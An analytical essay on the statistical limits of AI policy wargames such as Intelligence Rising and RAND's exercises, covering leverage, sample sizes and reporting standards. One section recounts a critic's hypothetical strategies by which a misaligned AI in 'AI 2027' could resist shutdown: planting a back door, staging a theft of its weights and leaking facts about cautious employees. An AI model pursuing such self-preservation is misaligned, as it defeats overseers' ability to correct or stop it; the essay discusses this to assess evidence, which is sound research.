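The experiment estimates the actor's minimum leverage, because leverage is the largest difference in outcomes between any two of the actor's choices and the researchers have tried only two. If a pause and a subsidy lead to equally good outcomes, a president might still have a lot of leverage through a third option.

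Fixing the president's choice is the most direct method. A staff member could play the president and order a pause in the second round of half the games. However, the other players may notice that this president is following a script, and if they don't believe in the pause, they may find it easy to defy.

Changing the instructions is more natural but dilutes the effect. Suppose 80 per cent of presidents order a pause when their instructions describe them as alarmed about AI, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If a pause raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points, the instructions raise it by only 18 points (0.6 × 30). The researcher can recover the 30-point effect by dividing 18 by 0.6, but only if the instructions affect the outcome through the pause alone. An alarmed president would probably also spend more on safety research, and the result would include the effect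 of that spending too.

Each game counts as one observation, however many people play in it. RAND's virus scenario had 119 participants across ten exercises, so it could supply only ten outcomes. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) likewise treats one game as a single measurement.

The best worked example is a nuclear strategy game about three fictional countries, Orange, Green and Purple, described in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built it to test whether high-precision, low-yield nuclear weapons and similar designs make players more likely to use nuclear weapons. Every action has a fixed cost and effect, and the online version logs all moves and messages automatically. Thousands of people have played it, in hundreds of games.

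Letchford and colleagues set five requirements for such an experiment. Researchers must assign players at random, be able to repeat the game, change one thing at a time, record players' actions in a form that needs little interpretation, and avoid steering players towards the expected result. The last requirement is the hardest for the AI exercises to meet, because their facilitators talk to the players throughout. In *Intelligence Rising*, a facilitator's remark about military force shifted a player's thinking from hacking to a military strike.

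To meet their own requirements, SIGNAL's designers had to give up the immersion of a traditional wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that seminar games offer. SIGNAL's countries are fictional because Letchford and colleagues did not want players to act as they imagined a particular country would. Using fictional countries in an AI exercise would keep Westerners from acting out their ideas about China, but it would also remove any chance of learning about China in particular. The rules would still need a number for how much safety research helps.

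### Which kinds of game can support the claim

In a 2020 RAND study on building better policy games, Elizabeth Bartels distinguishes four types. The middle column follows the summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

| Type of game | What it produces | Can it measure leverage? |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop | No, it collects beliefs about leverage |
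| Alternative conditions | Evidence of how decisions change when conditions change | Yes, with random assignment and an outcome that depends on the decisions |
| Innovation | New options that break with current policy | No, but it can find choices worth testing |
| Evaluation | A judgement of players' actions against a standard | Only if designers add a second version for comparison |

RAND's "Day After" games mostly combine system exploration with innovation, because notetakers record what players find uncertain and which capabilities they wish they had. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place *Intelligence Rising* closer to teaching games than to any of the four game types. The "Plan A" and "Optimal China" sessions resemble an alternative conditions game, with one game per condition.

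Wargamers disagree about how much even a well-designed comparison can establish. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) warns that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because it involves too many variables and may not be realistic enough. Random assignment and repetition deal with much of the first problem, since differences between groups tend to average out, but they don't make the game more realistic.

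In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) are more hopeful about how realistic wargames are. They argue that wargames have high "ecological validity", meaning that people behave in them much as they would in the real situation, because players are immersed in a scenario, deal with one another and face the consequences of their decisions, unlike in an ordinary survey. But they advise researchers to use games to explain behaviour, not to predict it.

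Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks this advice understates what the method can do. If researchers run a well-designed game many times and find that one factor changes how players act, they have reason to revise their estimate of that factor's effect outside the game, which is a kind of prediction. She also points out that no game puts players under the stress that leaders feel when they might lose a city.

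Tecott seems right about leverage, which is a claim about what would happen if somebody chose differently. How far to revise the estimate depends on where in the game the effect arises. Suppose Chinese players sign a treaty in 70 per cent of games when the American president is alarmed, and in 40 per cent otherwise. That difference comes from players' choices, and Kertzer's comparison of elites with the public is some reason to expect a similar effect among officials. But if the treaty then raises the chance of a safe AI from 50 to 80 per cent because the rules set those numbers, the game's designers chose the size of that effect. Changing one number in the rules can double a company's leverage. Researchers should therefore report an actor's leverage over other players' decisions separately from its leverage over the ending.

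### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose a change in the president's instructions really does raise the share of good outcomes from 30 to 60 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of games needed for each version is then roughly

**n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²**

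Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.45. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The result is (1.379 + 0.563)² / 0.09, or 41.9, so the experiment needs 42 games per version, or 84 in all.

The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* took almost four years to run 43 games. At that pace, an experiment of 84 games would take about seven and a half years. RAND ran 52 sessions in its programme's first year and could finish 84 in about 19 months, but only if it used one scenario instead of nine and found at least 840 players. Detecting smaller effects would require far more games.

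| True share of good outcomes | Games per version | Games in all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 84 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | 186 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | 712 |

Few actors in a complicated game are likely to move the outcome by 30 percentage points on their own, so the last two rows are probably more realistic. A handful of games is close to useless for measuring a role's leverage. With four games per version, a standard exact test gives a significant result only if one version ends well every time and the other never does. If the true rates of good endings are 60 and 30 per cent, this happens in about 3 per cent of experiments.

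Researchers could use fewer games by recording the probability of a safe outcome instead of the result of the final dice roll. When a team in *Intelligence Rising* deploys an AI with a 60 per cent chance of being safe, they could record 60 per cent as the outcome, because the roll adds no information about anybody's decisions. If the average rises from 30 to 60 per cent between versions, and individual games typically differ from their version's average by about 20 percentage points, about nine games per version would be enough, instead of 42. Somebody would still have to choose a figure for games that end in war before the roll.

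Researchers could also write a detailed position for the last turn and have every group play only that turn, which might take an hour. This would suit a question about deployment but not one about trust, since the players would not have seen any promises broken earlier in the game.

### What the *Intelligence Rising* records contain

After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form with the type of group, any changes to the format and the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages. They also rated how prominent eleven themes were, including military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. They completed forms for 17 of the 43 games, or 40 per cent, and wrote client reports for about a quarter.

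For the published study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from the games they had run, as a reminder. The facilitators listed their answers to three questions separately, then met to group them into themes. Working separately first was a sensible precaution, because people who start with a discussion tend to adopt the first confident answer. But the facilitators were still not independent, since they had been sharing their observations with each other for years.

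The first question was which insights decision-makers needed to hear. That is reasonable for an article meant to give advice, but it encourages facilitators to recall games with a clear lesson. They might easily forget a dull game in which a treaty held and nobody attacked anyone. If facilitators were also more likely to fill in a form after an exciting game, the forms would not correct this bias.

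The article mostly describes frequency with phrases like "in most games", "quite a few" and "a large minority", so readers can't calculate how much more often one event followed another. Publishing the ratings of the eleven themes for each game would be a start. The core rules barely changed over the period, which makes these games easier to compare than most.

Tecott raises a further difficulty with teaching games. A designer who wants players to leave more worried about escalation may make different choices from one who wants to measure it. Adjudicators with a lesson in mind sometimes push a game towards that lesson without acknowledging it.

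### What a count of zero can establish

The finding that no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns is unusual because it gives a number. Facilitators are also more likely to be right about "never" than about "a third of the time", because they would have remembered a team that stopped at the last moment.

Zero cases in 43 games do not imply a rate of zero. If teams delay with probability p in each game and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 games is (1 − p)⁴³. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

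**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.067**

So the record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. The bound should be a little higher, because the facilitators offered the choice in "almost all" games, not all of them.

Dependence between the games matters more. Each of the three facilitators may have phrased the offer in a way that discouraged teams from accepting it. In the extreme case, a facilitator's phrasing would determine every team's answer in his games, and the 43 games would amount to three observations.

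| What counts as an independent observation | Number | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every game | 43 | 7% |
| Every game with a form | 17 | 16% |
| Every facilitator | 3 | 63% |

The first row is too optimistic, for the reasons the facilitators give, and the last is too pessimistic, because the players differed from game to game and made the decision themselves. The true figure is probably between 7 and 20 per cent, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how similar each facilitator's games were.

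These bounds cover only the error from seeing some of the possible games with the same sort of players, rules and final turn. They don't apply to real companies, because a board such as Google's is not a random draw from those games. Most of the groups asked to play because they were interested in AI, and the most cautious of them may have paused before the choice arose. A thousand independent games without a delay would lower the bound to 0.3 per cent, but it would be just as unclear whether a real company would wait.

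### What RAND's records contain

RAND's sessions are closer to an experiment in one respect, because different groups face the same scenario. Notetakers record what players imply as well as what they say, and analysts who watched the sessions then look for what recurs in the notes.

Smith and colleagues make only modest claims for these notes, leaving judgements about the best policies to later analysis, once RAND has run a scenario often enough to identify trends. Girven is more ambitious. He calls the sessions a "growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI and expects them to show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To show that, RAND would need a standard for a good decision and two versions of a scenario that differ only in speed, not just more runs of the present kind.

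The November 2026 report by Shenk, Girven and colleagues is larger, with 26 games, and adds recommendations. According to its summary, these are the measures that participants believe necessary. The summary mentions no comparison between versions of a game. The games also cover two scenarios, so each scenario was run fewer than 26 times.

Players were almost certain to warn of mass job losses, because the scenarios depict AI causing profound economic disruption. Their warnings are still informative, since they could have dismissed the danger or trusted existing welfare programmes to cope. But the warnings show what people expect after reading a briefing about such disruption. A version in which AI raised productivity without displacing many workers would show how much of the worry came from the briefing.

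### Strategies that nobody tried

People also draw conclusions from what players fail to do. In one of the two endings of "AI 2027", a company discovers that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned. An oversight committee restricts it and later shuts it down. A critic asked why Agent-4 had not protected itself sooner. It was responsible for the company's cybersecurity, so it could have hidden a back door in the network, or let a competitor steal a copy of it and blamed the theft on the difficulty of defence. It could also have leaked embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to slow down.

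Kokotajlo replied that these strategies were plausible. He said none of them had come up in his team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and he was right not to treat their absence as a rebuttal. He also doubted that all of them were low-risk, and called the objection the best the team had received so far.

How much the absence means depends on how likely players were to think of the strategy, which the absence alone can't show. Suppose a back door would have worked, and any AI player who thought of it would have tried it. If a player has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of it in each game, it would be missing from all 25 games about once in 7,500 times (0.7²⁵). If the chance is 2 per cent, it would be missing from all 25 about 60 per cent of the time (0.98²⁵).

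Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped develop the crisis games of the Cold War, observed that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. He used this to argue for games, because an opponent may do something the planner could not have imagined. A move that appears in a game is good evidence that someone could think of it. But a dozen players may all miss a move that a superhuman AI might think of at once.

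No team chose to delay deployment, even though the facilitators had described that option to nearly every team that was about to deploy. This absence is different because a lack of imagination can't explain it.

Designers could use the same device for strategies. In half of the games, the AI player would receive a card describing the back door, the staged theft and the leaks. If players with the card often use these strategies and players without it never do, earlier players didn't use them because they hadn't thought of them. If players with the card still decline, they probably consider the strategies too risky, and the facilitator can ask why. Asking outside readers for ideas takes less work than running more games. The critic of "AI 2027" found three strategies without playing.

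### What a good report of a game should disclose

Rubel wrote in 2006 that wargamers had no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game was fatally flawed, and that organisational politics too often determined how people judged the prominent ones. Readers of an AI exercise can judge it for themselves if the report includes the following:

- the purpose of the games, and any comparison that the designers planned before the first one
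- every game they ran, including those that went badly
- the full scenario, rules and role instructions, with any changes between games
- who played each role, how the organisers found them and who assigned the roles
- for each important choice, how many teams reached it, how many heard about it from the facilitator and how many took it
- each ruling that changed the course of a game, with the odds and the reason
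- anything the organisers reversed or replayed
- which institutions the designers assumed would keep working, and for how long.

Reversals can change the meaning of a whole exercise. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. Anyone who knew only the final result would have drawn the wrong lesson about the fleet.

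Some of this information is sensitive. Officials may speak freely only if nobody can identify them, and an AI company that pays for a session may not want its executives' choices published. Organisers could describe the backgrounds of each role's players without naming anyone, as RAND does in its table of players by rank. They could also delay publication where a scenario reveals a real weakness.

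Even a few counts would help. For the delay finding, an invented entry might show that 38 of the 43 games had a team ready to deploy, that the facilitator offered a delay in 36 of them, that no team accepted, and that written records exist for 15 of the 36. If the games were independent, a reader who trusts the facilitators' memories could put the upper bound on the acceptance rate at 8 per cent, and a reader who trusts only the written records could put it at 18 per cent.
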